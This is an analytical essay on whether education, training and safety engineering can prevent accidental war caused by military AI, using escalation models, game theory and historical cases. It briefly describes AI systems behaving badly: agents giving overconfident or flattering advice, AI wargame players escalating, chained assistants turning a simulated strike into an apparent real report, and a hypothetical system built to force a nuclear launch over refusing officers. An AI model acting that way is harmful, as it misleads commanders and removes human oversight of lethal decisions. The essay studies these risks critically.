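# Human choice and technological inevitability in military AI: can education, training and safety engineering prevent accidental war?

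## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human eyes or judgement, such as sorting intelligence, finding targets, steering drones and advising commanders. Much of it is already in service. Thorne reports in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* that in August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems that its forces were using to strike targets. The US armed forces use the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, an American company, to assign tasks to drones and support commanders' decisions.

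Scholars and officials have mostly studied what AI systems do once a war is under way. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, instead examine how AI may affect the decision to start one. They expect existing systems to contribute directly to such decisions and call this "imminent and inevitable". Palantir similarly treats AI weapons as inevitable, and says the open question is "who will build them and for what purpose".

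### Schneider's argument

*Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, a 2026 opinion article by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, disputes the idea that the technology settles the outcome. Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution in Stanford, argues that new technologies seldom give anyone a lasting advantage in taking and holding territory. But leaders become readier to strike first, she argues, when they think they have gained such an advantage or that a rival's weapon leaves them exposed. Her own evidence for this is a wargame about cyber weapons.

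People who know least are the most likely to make this mistake. Schneider attributes this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to see their own errors. Leaders also overrate a technology when every other option looks bad, or when it seems likely to give them what they already wanted.

She argues that AI makes matters worse because many AI agents present their recommendations with too much confidence, and because the people who will use them in war include young soldiers new to combat and political leaders new to military affairs. Users with no practice in questioning AI may fall into what she calls "binary trust", believing either everything it tells them, which invites accidents and unintended routes to war, or nothing, which leaves them unable to act when action is needed. Leaving the final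 decision to a person does not solve this, since a young missile officer or a new president may not understand how uncertain the output is.

Schneider then argues that people choose how the military uses AI. Officers and officials pick the suppliers, algorithms and tasks, and decide how their staff will work with the technology. She compares those who blame AI for future wars with those who blamed railways and telegraphs for the First World War. Because people make these decisions, they can improve them, and she proposes three measures. She writes that teaching decision-makers about the technology's limits and training users to question it will reduce overconfidence, and that putting safety first in development will reduce accidental failures.

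These are two claims, and one could be true without the other. Armed forces might be free to train their users but find that the training does nothing, or the training might work well in a laboratory while competition between states leaves no army willing to spend time on it. Schneider gives more evidence for the danger than for the remedy. She cites her wargame, studies of overconfidence among teachers and investors, and games in which AI agents played recklessly, but no case in which anyone tried education, training or safety work and measured what changed. Her "will decrease" is a forecast, which is reasonable in an opinion article but needs testing.

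### What makes a war accidental

An accidental war is one that begins because of a technical failure, a human error or false information, and that leaders would not otherwise have fought. Some scholars use a stricter definition. *The problem with accidental war* (Quackenbush, 2023) describes it as a crisis that spirals out of control until war breaks out without anyone having decided on it. A president who orders an attack after a false report of incoming missiles has decided to fight, so her war is accidental only under the wider definition. That definition suits AI better because bad information is what people fear from it, but applying it requires judging what the president would have done had she known the truth.

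The word "accident" covers several kinds of event. A technical failure is a fault in equipment, such as a sensor reporting missiles that do not exist. An unauthorised action is one taken by forces that ignore their orders or never received clear ones. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a monograph on escalation from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of Lexington in April 1775, where somebody fired although neither commander had ordered it, and more than six years of fighting followed. The monograph says that the shot started the war but was not its cause.

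Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that widens or intensifies a conflict in a way the actor did not foresee. In 1950, for example, United Nations forces deliberately advanced into North Korea, and China responded by sending in its army. No equipment failure or disobedience was involved. American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene.

A leader may also act deliberately on false information. In August 1964, two American destroyers spent hours defending themselves against North Vietnamese attacks that historians now agree never took place. The United States answered with air strikes, and Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in defence of South Vietnam. *Dangerous Thresholds* treats such cases as closely related to accidental escalation. Nobody can tell from the ships' logs whether the United States would have stayed out of a larger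 war if no attack had been reported.

According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, designers can make mechanical failures rarer but not eliminate them, and better training can reduce operators' errors. But preventing inadvertent escalation requires knowledge of the adversary, and teaching officers to doubt a computer's output does not help them predict which actions Beijing would consider escalatory.

Schneider's overconfident leader is not clearly a case of accidental war. A government that attacks because it overrates its own cyber weapon has made a bad bet, without any false report or malfunction. *Mistaken and Accidental Wars* (Kapitonenko, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of war in its title, and counts a decision to fight as mistaken if it was a losing bet on the information reasonably available at the time, whatever the outcome. Education could prevent many mistaken wars without reducing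 the number of accidental ones.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an identification, a target or a course of action, which a person may accept or reject. For example, a program might mark a lorry in drone footage as a missile launcher and leave an officer to decide whether to fire. A report commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the outputs as analyses, recommendations and predictions. Wolf's *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* includes the human's final decision in the definition.

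The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists autonomous weapons separately because, once someone activates them, they can select and attack targets without further human action. Erskine and Miller describe how such automation might start a war, for instance when unmanned vessels meet at sea or a system responds automatically to a cyberattack. In these cases, training users to question the system's output comes too late, and only the engineering or an earlier decision not to deploy the system can stop the error.

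Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an officer thinks a vehicle looks like a lorry but fires because the screen labels it a launcher. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) points out that this tendency is especially acute under high pressure, when people have little time to cross-check. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated recommendation that the user should have accepted. For example, a radar operator insists that a contact is hostile after the software has correctly identified it as an airliner. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) compares research on automation bias, which finds people overconfident in AI, with research on algorithm aversion, which finds them more cautious as the stakes rise.

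Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how often the system is right in the task at hand. Suppose a program identifies vehicles correctly 95 times in 100 by day and 60 times in 100 at night. An analyst with calibrated trust relies on it by day and looks for other evidence at night. Telling her to be more sceptical in general would not produce this, because she would then reject correct identifications as well as wrong ones.

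Researchers can measure these habits fairly directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public by having participants classify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the recommendation was correct, and they presented the AI algorithm either with high confidence or as still in testing. Participants in a control group were told that their team couldn't reach them, and they got no advice and no chance to change their answer. Someone who abandons a right answer for the algorithm's wrong one has made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no warning.

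### From a software error to a war

Software can lead to war in five steps: a system makes an error, a user accepts it, a commander acts on it, an adversary responds, and fighting follows. In spring 2026, a chatbot misread a Chinese ship's cargo, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when an official caught the error.

Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND analysis of nuclear risk between the United States and Russia, draws a similar path as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the events that must coincide to produce it. A launch on a false alarm needs a false indication of attack, its promotion to a higher level of alarm, and leaders who choose to launch. Take away any of these and the missiles stay where they are. Because all the conditions must hold together, their probabilities multiply, and the same goes for the five links:

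accidental wars per year = *E* × *a* × *c* × *r* × *f*

Here *E* is the number of serious system errors per year and *a* is the share of them that users accept. Commanders act on a share *c* of the accepted errors, adversaries respond to a share *r* of those actions, and a share *f* of the responses leads to war. If, to use invented figures, there are 100 errors a year and every share is one in ten, the result is one war per century.

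| Link | Measure aimed at it | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The system errs | Safety engineering | Test records, accident investigations |
| The user accepts the error | Verification training | Experiments, accident investigations |
| The commander acts on it | Education of decision-makers | Wargames, incidents |
| The adversary responds | None of the three | Wargames, history of crises |
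| Fighting follows | None of the three | History of crises |

Halving any one factor halves the risk if the others stay the same, but they may change. If engineers halve the number of errors, and users trust the system more as a result and accept twice as large a share of the remaining errors, the risk is unchanged. Tension between states changes several factors at once. In Barrett's model, a crisis adds a class of minor alarms that would be harmless in calm times but become dangerous because operators cannot resolve them before leaders have to decide.

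Checking a report against other sources can give false confidence if they all derive from the same one. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical military exercise that includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. By then the exercise label has been lost, and the receiving officer sees three consistent reports of an invented event. Training officers to look for a second source, but not to ask where that source got its information, would not help here.

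Schneider's list leaves out integrators, the term Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) use in *Integrators at War* for the staff who fit new software into an existing command structure and explain developers and users to each other. In 1942 American codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway partly because Japanese users kept repeating a codeword for the place. Müller and colleagues attribute this to poor integration, particularly poor education of the users. A programme confined to developers and front-line users could miss integrators, who affect both how often a system errs in practice and how readily users believe it.

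### Why no study measures accidental war itself

Almost no war is generally agreed to have been accidental. Quackenbush argues that theorists have relied on a category with hardly any real cases, and that even the First World War, the usual example, resulted from deliberate choices. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds few conflicts that policymakers did not authorise and many crises in which leaders held back. For example, Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), drawing on the historian Geoffrey Blainey's survey of wars since the seventeenth century, argue that a military mishap may be a pretext for war but not its cause.

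The sceptics are probably right about the past, but the risk may not be negligible. If there has been no accidental nuclear war in about 80 years, and those years were roughly alike, a standard statistical bound still allows a yearly risk of up to almost 4 per cent. Kapitonenko also gives a reason to doubt that accident and choice can be neatly separated. Leaders in a crisis sometimes raise the danger on purpose to frighten the other side, which makes an accident more likely.

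Accidental wars are too rare for their frequency to show whether education, training or safety engineering prevents them. If training cut the rate from one accidental war per century to one every two centuries, we would expect about ten wars in a thousand years without the training and five with it. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

Some people would also fail to recognise an accidental war as accidental. Müller and colleagues compare AI advice with encryption. When a code fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it, which eventually reveals the failure. But when a state strikes first because an AI system classified troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can find out whether the attack was coming, so they call the failure "unfalsifiable".

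Researchers therefore measure earlier links in the causal chain, using methods with different limits. History can show whether governments had alternatives and how crises turned into wars, but the cases are few and we judge them with hindsight. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as whether safer systems lead states to take more risks, but they don't supply real-world rates. Experiments are the best evidence on whether users accept errors, because random assignment separates the effect of training from the traits of people who volunteer for it, but participants make their choices at a screen with no lives at stake.

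Wargames cover later steps in the chain, the commander's action and the adversary's reply. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) explains that they put people in situations for which real data are scarce. Games played by language models instead give information about language models. The usual weakness of wargames is small samples. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game among AI players that stayed short of war until the designers gave one side an explicit goal, and its authors concede that they cannot tell why from a few runs.

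Accident investigations follow people under real pressure through several links at once, but investigators seldom study the thousands of cases in which nothing went wrong. Much of this record concerns older automation, though it is still relevant to AI if the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is right that AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability, only more room for error and miscalculation. Near misses with current systems show that the early links can occur, and sometimes that a check worked, but not how many errors went unnoticed. The policies, courses and test records of armed forces are the most direct evidence about choice, since they document what institutions did when they could have acted differently. They are weak evidence about whether those choices had the intended effect, because an army can record that 10,000 soldiers completed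 a course without knowing whether any of them would catch a false target.

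## Is military AI inevitable? The argument and the historical cases

Technological determinism is the view that technology, or the competition to own it, determines what societies and armies do, regardless of what individuals choose. People who call military AI inevitable seldom say how much of this they believe. They may mean that the technology will exist, that armies will adopt it, that it will take a particular form, such as a drone that picks its own targets, or that armies will use it in a particular way, such as letting it fire without an officer's approval.

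Nobody can now seriously argue that armies will not adopt AI. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than to a weapon like a missile or a tank. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, also use electricity as their model for how such general-purpose technologies transform armed forces. An army in 1920 could hardly have refused electricity, but its generals still decided which electrical equipment to buy, such as searchlights or field telephones.

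Palantir says that someone will build AI weapons but leaves open their purpose, which is most of what Schneider wants people to decide. Palantir also sells such systems, and a customer who thinks the weapons will be built anyway has one less reason to hold off buying them.

The risk of accidental war depends mainly on what form military AI takes and how militaries use it, since nearly the same targeting code can either require an officer's approval before firing or fire by itself.

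### How competition could take the choice away

The best argument for inevitability relies on competition between states and does not assume that machines have any power of their own. Suppose twenty states organise their armies in twenty different ways, some of which suit the weapons of the day better than others. States with the better arrangements win more wars and grow richer, and the others copy them, lose territory or disappear. After a century the surviving armies look much alike, though nobody planned it.

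The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. In his account, military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation can last, and how much room this leaves for individual choice depends mainly on the scale of analysis. Competition may explain most of what happens across a whole system of states over a century, while the people in one defence ministry may explain more of what happens there over five years.

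Some historical evidence supports this argument. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 per cent, China's was 6 and India's less than 2, according to figures Scharre takes from the historian Paul Kennedy. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed adoption. In their account, competition affects adoption by changing what leaders are willing to do, so different leaders may still respond differently.

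States have responded differently to foreign pressure. Japan rebuilt its state under such pressure in the late nineteenth century, while Qing China tried and failed. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, look for the reason in the beliefs of the two countries' elites as well as in the threats they faced. Competition can also be slow to eliminate states that fall behind. Russia's output per head grew by only 7 per cent between 1830 and 1890, while Britain's and Germany's more than doubled, yet in 1914 Russia was still a great power whose army frightened Germany.

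Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues more specifically that each human check delays a decision by a few seconds or minutes. If a rival removes the check and reacts faster, the slower side may have to do the same, even if the machine's decisions are worse. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if competitors turned to "Terminators" whose decisions were faster but bad.

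In one small area of war, events already move too fast for people to make every decision. Since at least the 1980s, some air and missile defences have had an automatic mode, which people switch on when threats arrive too quickly to handle one by one. Scharre told Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that he expects this area to grow over several decades, until swarms of thousands of drones fight along a whole front and commanders watch like coaches from the sidelines. He compares the danger to stock markets, where trading programs act in milliseconds and prices sometimes collapse before anyone can intervene. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when this happens, but armies at war have no outside authority that could halt the fighting.

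This argument is strong for drone combat and missile defence. It is much weaker for the decision to go to war, because a government often has days to decide, although a leader warned of nuclear missiles may have only minutes. A cabinet gains little from receiving a summary of enemy troop movements ten seconds sooner. Fighting could outpace that decision if automated forces clashed at sea and widened the conflict before the cabinet met, which Scharre calls a "flash war". But he does not think any of this settles what armies must do. He told Rodriguez that armies can choose how to implement the technology, and that working out how best to use a new weapon has usually mattered more than getting it first.

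### When a state can afford to hold back

A small game helps show when a state can keep people in the decision to fire even though its rival may not. Two states, A and B, each choose either to require an officer's approval before their AI-guided weapons fire ("restrain") or to remove that requirement ("automate"). The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each state, with A's number first.

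| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by automating. If B automates, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by automating. Whatever B does, A does better by automating, and the same is true for B. Both therefore automate and get 2, though they would each have got 3 if both had shown restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if the states play it only once, restraint is not stable.

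Robert Jervis, a political scientist who taught this game to beginners, recalls in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) that students occasionally asked who had put the people in that situation. That is a good question here too, because the numbers depend on the weapons and on what governments did earlier.

Suppose the automated weapons make so many mistakes that using them against a restrained rival is worth only 2 instead of 4, while the other numbers stay the same. If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain as well, because 3 is better than 2. If B automates, A still prefers to automate. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both states restrain and one in which both automate, and each state's choice depends on what it expects from the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, the two options are worth:

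restrain: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

automate: 2

A therefore restrains if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If speed matters more, A needs to be more confident that B will restrain. Suppose A would lose its fleet if it faced an automated rival while its officers still approved each shot, and it values that outcome at −2 instead of 1. Restraining is then worth 5*p* − 2, and A restrains only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will too.

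A state can hold back without trusting its rival only if automating would leave it worse off whatever the rival did. In the assurance game, this would be true if A got 0.5 from automating when B also automated, because A would get 1 by restraining. An army that believes its software is unreliable enough to lower the payoff this much keeps its officers in the decision out of self-interest.

Restraint can also survive in the prisoner's dilemma if the states expect to play again. Suppose each state holds back until the other automates, then automates permanently. A state that automates first gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later one, instead of 3 each time. It gains nothing by cheating if the chance of another round is at least one half. If it can hide its automation for two rounds, that chance has to be at least about 71 per cent. Software is easy to hide, and Scharre told Rodriguez that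 governments can count each other's ships and tanks but find it very hard to compare algorithms.

Governments choose according to the payoffs they believe they face. A leader who overrates AI may put the payoff from automating at 4 when a better-informed leader would put it at 2, and so may automate when restraint would have served him better. Teaching leaders about the technology's limits could therefore affect which systems they adopt, as well as how they interpret the output. Education can encourage restraint in this way only while those limits exist. If engineers made the automated weapon reliable, an accurate course would teach leaders that the payoff was 4.

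### Competition without an arms race

In 2015 AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Scharre replied in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He used political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which rivals of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 25. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In 2025 Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition" over which armed forces would learn to use the technology best.

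These figures give a share of the budget, not a growth rate. Private companies also pay for most AI development, so an army can acquire a lot of AI without spending much. The argument from selection requires only that states fear falling behind, not that they are in an arms race, and Scharre accepts that they have this fear. He describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond. His historical example is poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

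Still, his article contains good evidence that armed forces rush for reasons that have little to do with a rival. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. No other country was about to field a better tiltrotor, but schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

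Talk of an arms race may also help to start one. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, write that states use the rhetoric of fierce international competition to make weapons research look urgent and legitimate. In an assurance game, such rhetoric gives the rival a reason to lower its estimate of *p*. Scharre advises governments not to claim that an AI arms race is under way, because rivals who believe it may cut corners on testing. Other researchers have modelled this problem formally.

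*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article, also questions how much advantage there is to compete for. It describes AI as automated prediction, which is useful only to an organisation that has good data and clear judgements about what to predict and what to do with the result. A ride-hailing company has both, because it has records of a great many trips and everyone agrees that the goal is to get passengers to their destinations. In war, data are scarce because wars are rare and differ from one another, and the enemy tries to corrupt the data that exist. Commanders, politicians and allies also disagree about the aim. The article examines eight conditions under which machine learning tends to succeed. Only one, tolerance for error, looks easier to meet in war than in business, and that tolerance does not extend to nuclear operations.

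Its main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel advising on its software. He argued that nobody could write reliable software for an attack whose missiles and decoys were unknown, or test it under realistic conditions before it was needed. People told him they knew the shield could not be built, but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. If he reported them correctly, the Soviet threat was not their main reason for supporting it.

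Parts of the article are out of date. It described logistics, administration and intelligence as the most promising uses, but three years later Ukraine was using dozens of AI systems to strike targets. AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks also do more than predict. But the point about judgement holds however capable the software is, because someone still has to decide what an attack is for and what risk to civilians is acceptable. This weakens the argument from selection, because if automation helps only armies with suitable data, procedures and staff, an army that automates a task too early may lose to one that waited.

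"Institutions decide" does not mean the same as "people choose", though. Parnas could resign from the panel, but he could not stop the programme.

### The railway timetables of 1914

Schneider's own historical example is the First World War. After an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June 1914, Austria-Hungary prepared to punish Serbia. Russia backed Serbia, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. The German war plan relied on railways. Germany could mobilise faster than Russia, so it planned to send most of its army west, defeat France and turn east before the Russians were ready. Each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made the plan less likely to work.

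Taylor (1969), in *War by Timetable*, concluded that railway timetables had "imposed" the First World War on Europe's statesmen. He wrote that "the deterrent failed to deter" and suggested that readers might find a contemporary moral in this. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, compares sending the first train to pushing the nuclear button, but notes that stopping the trains later was difficult but not technically impossible.

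In the main essay of *New Light on 1914?*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg replies that the leaders understood what mobilisation meant. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on early preparations that would let it mobilise faster. It tried to keep them secret, which he takes as a sign that it knew they were dangerous. On 30 July the French urged Russia to say it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. German leaders also had choices. When Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, he abandoned his earlier policy and, at 3 a.m. the next day, demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated solution.

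Russia ordered general mobilisation that same day, and there was no more time to negotiate. Trachtenberg calls the argument that mobilisation cut the talks short "largely correct", but adds that the governments became interested in talking only because military preparations made war look likely. On this account, the Russians took a known risk to show their resolve, and the gamble failed.

Other historians blame different people, but they give the timetables even less weight. In replies to Trachtenberg, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong, and Stephen Schuker also mainly blames Germany. In the discussion *Beginning the Great War* (Mulligan, Otte and Röhl, 2014), Röhl says that German leaders carried out a plan. Herwig reports that eleven scholars concluded that, in each country they studied, a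 group of five, eight or perhaps ten people decided on war.

The beliefs of these small groups mattered as well as their aims. Van Evera (1984) argues that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage by 1914, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had it and that wars would be short. Had the generals understood the effect of railways, they would have had reason to choose a different policy. This is good evidence for Schneider's view that overconfidence in technology is dangerous. It is less encouraging about education, because many of the people who misjudged the railways were professional soldiers who had studied war for decades.

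Taylor was right that plans made before a crisis can limit leaders' choices during it, and this matters for AI. On 1 August the Kaiser, hoping that France would stay out, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east instead. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. In 1913 his staff had stopped updating its separate plan for a war in the east. People had chosen the timetable before the crisis, but the Kaiser found out what that choice meant when it was almost too late to change it. A president who first learns during a crisis what an automated system will do is in a similar position. Educating decision-makers would therefore do most good in peacetime, before officials approve the plans and the software.

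One war cannot show how much technology constrains leaders in general. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) also warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without stating them. Cases in which states tried to limit a weapon test this constraint more directly.

### Blinding lasers and submarines

In October 1995 a conference in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had offered one for sale that year, and the US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled. More than 100 states have since joined the ban, and nobody has documented an army using these weapons on any scale. Armies gave up blinding lasers but went on using other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

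The rules for submarines failed. Under a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol that Germany also joined, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before bringing its passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. Hitler had ordered his captains to follow the rules, and this captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser. The British government took the attack as the start of unrestricted submarine warfare. Germany gradually relaxed its rules over the following months, and in August 1940 it declared a total blockade of Britain. The United States had entered the First World War partly because of German submarine attacks on shipping, but in December 1941 its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare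 against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Most of the difference comes from how much each rule weakened the states that obeyed it. An army without blinding lasers can still shoot its enemies, or dazzle them with lasers that do no permanent harm. A submarine that surfaces to search a ship gives up concealment, its main protection, and has no room for the ship's passengers. In the First World War, Britain had hidden guns on decoy merchant ships to sink submarines that surfaced to follow the rules. A state gained little by breaking the laser ban even if its rivals kept to it, as in the assurance game. Navies that depended on cutting off an enemy's trade faced something closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

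Violations of the laser ban are also easier to detect than violations of the submarine rules were. The ban applies to a weapon's design, which outsiders can often recognise from a sales brochure or a captured weapon. The submarine rules applied to how a captain used his boat at sea, and the boat looked the same whether he obeyed them or not. But the laser ban has been tested less severely, since no state losing a major war has yet thought that blinding lasers could win it.

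A rule that an officer must approve every AI-guided strike has the weaknesses of the submarine rules. It restricts how weapons are used, it slows strikes, and a rival cannot easily see whether anyone is following it. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be closer to the laser ban in one respect, because most leaders want to keep that decision for themselves and would give up little by agreeing, but it would still be hard to verify. Accidents could also threaten any such agreement. If an AI system misidentified a ship and sank it, as a submarine did with the *Athenia*, the other side might reasonably conclude that the agreement was over.

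### Whose choice it is

Defence ministries and generals make the choices about military AI, and suppliers have some influence, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic showed in 2026. Schneider argues that the type of government matters too. Authoritarian leaders tend to distrust their officers, so they may prefer AI agents that always obey. She expects such agents to flatter the leader and support what he already wants, and thinks designers could leave out the empathy or horror that sometimes stops a person from killing. At the extreme, a leader might build a system to ensure a nuclear launch went ahead even if his subordinates refused to push the button.

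Schneider derives this from research on how authoritarian governments run their armies, but the Soviet record supports only part of it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system, VRYAN, to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The system was supposed to improve on human judgment, but it still depended on people for its data. According to Scharre's account to Rodriguez, the KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so they filled the system with worthless reports. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders, but it left the final decision to launch to officers in a bunker.

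If Schneider is right about some leaders, their preferences also limit what other states can do. In the assurance game, B's ruler might fear a coup and value obedient weapons so highly that automating is worth 2 more to him in every case. He then gets 4 by automating, whatever A does, and at most 3 by restraining. A has no such fear and would prefer to restrain if B did, but it knows that B will automate, so its best reply is to automate too. A democracy might train its officers well and test its software carefully, and still find that a foreign ruler's decision had determined its own choice about speed.

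This is the most serious objection to Schneider's claim that people decide, and it applies to some decisions much more than others. Teaching a missile officer to question what is on the screen takes hours in peacetime and gives an enemy no opening. Using that skill in battle takes seconds, and in air defence or a fight between drone swarms, a fast rival may not leave enough time. A government with several days to decide whether to attack can look for independent evidence, however fast its rival's weapons are.

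## Models of when safety work lowers the risk

An army may be free to make its AI systems safer and still have as many accidents as before, because people tend to use a safer system more. For a decision-support system, the arithmetic is:

harmful actions per year = *U* × *q* × *a* × *m*

Here *U* is the number of times people use the system, *q* is its error rate, *a* is again the share of errors that users accept, and *m* is the share of accepted errors that later checks miss.

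Suppose, as an illustration, that analysts consult a target-recognition program 10,000 times a year and it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, producing 200 errors. The analysts accept half of these errors, and a second officer misses one in ten of those accepted, so the army takes 10 harmful actions a year. A training course then halves the acceptance rate to 25 per cent, which reduces harmful actions to 5 a year. Encouraged by this, commanders double the use of the program to 20,000 consultations a year, and harmful actions return to 10.

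A smaller increase in use can have the same effect if the new tasks are harder. Suppose the commanders add only 2,000 consultations, all at night, when the program is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Those produce another 200 errors. The trained analysts accept 50 of them, and the second officer misses 5 of those 50. The total is again 10, although use has grown by only a fifth.

The course has not made accidents rarer, but in the first case the army gets twice as much work for the same number of harmful actions. Researchers testing the analysts would also judge the course a success, because experiments measure *a*.

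### When people spend safety on capability

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write the trade-off between safety and performance as:

*s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, *p* is the system's performance, *X* is the computing power used for safety, and *A* is how effectively it is used. The exponent α measures how well safety grows with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. If better safety knowledge doubles *A*, the odds double as long as performance stays the same. But if θ is 2, developers cancel that gain by raising performance 41 per cent.

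Risk compensation means responding to greater safety by taking more risk. Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* work out when to expect it from a single decision-maker with no rival. *C* measures how capable a system she deploys and how widely, and *S* measures the safety work available to her. Trammell assumes that she avoids a catastrophe with probability exp(−*C*/*S*). A catastrophe is worth 0 to her, and avoiding one is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system.

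As *C* rises, her prize grows at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and her chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. She raises *C* until the two rates are equal, so she chooses *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. Her chance of survival is then exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)), which falls as *S* rises if *k* is positive. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 1, she deploys nothing and runs no risk. If *S* rises to 2, she deploys a system and has a 61 per cent chance of survival, which falls to 47 per cent at *S* = 4.

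This extreme result holds only if more capability is always worth having. Suppose instead that anything beyond *C* = 3 is useless. At *S* = 4 she has already reached that limit, so further safety work no longer leads her to add capability, and her chance of survival climbs to 74 per cent at *S* = 10 and 90 per cent at *S* = 30. Trammell thinks aviation went this way. Nobody would fly if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Early safety work therefore made crashes more common by making flying worthwhile, and later work made each flight much safer.

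Safety work is therefore likely to backfire when decision-makers would rather have no system than a disaster, and when fear of disaster keeps them well below the capability they would otherwise choose. Fear of accidents does not always restrain armies in this way. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020, and the armed forces treated this as normal. Making a truck safer for an organisation that already tolerates so many accidents will probably save lives. Fear of error is a major reason for keeping AI out of nuclear launch, however, and a modest gain in reliability could weaken that reason.

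Trammell's model also gives a good argument for educating decision-makers. A decision-maker who overestimates the amount of safety work done by a factor of two will choose *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *S* = 4, *k* = 1 and no limit on useful capability, she deploys 7 units instead of 3, and her chance of survival drops from 47 to 17 per cent. Correcting her belief would return it to 47 per cent.

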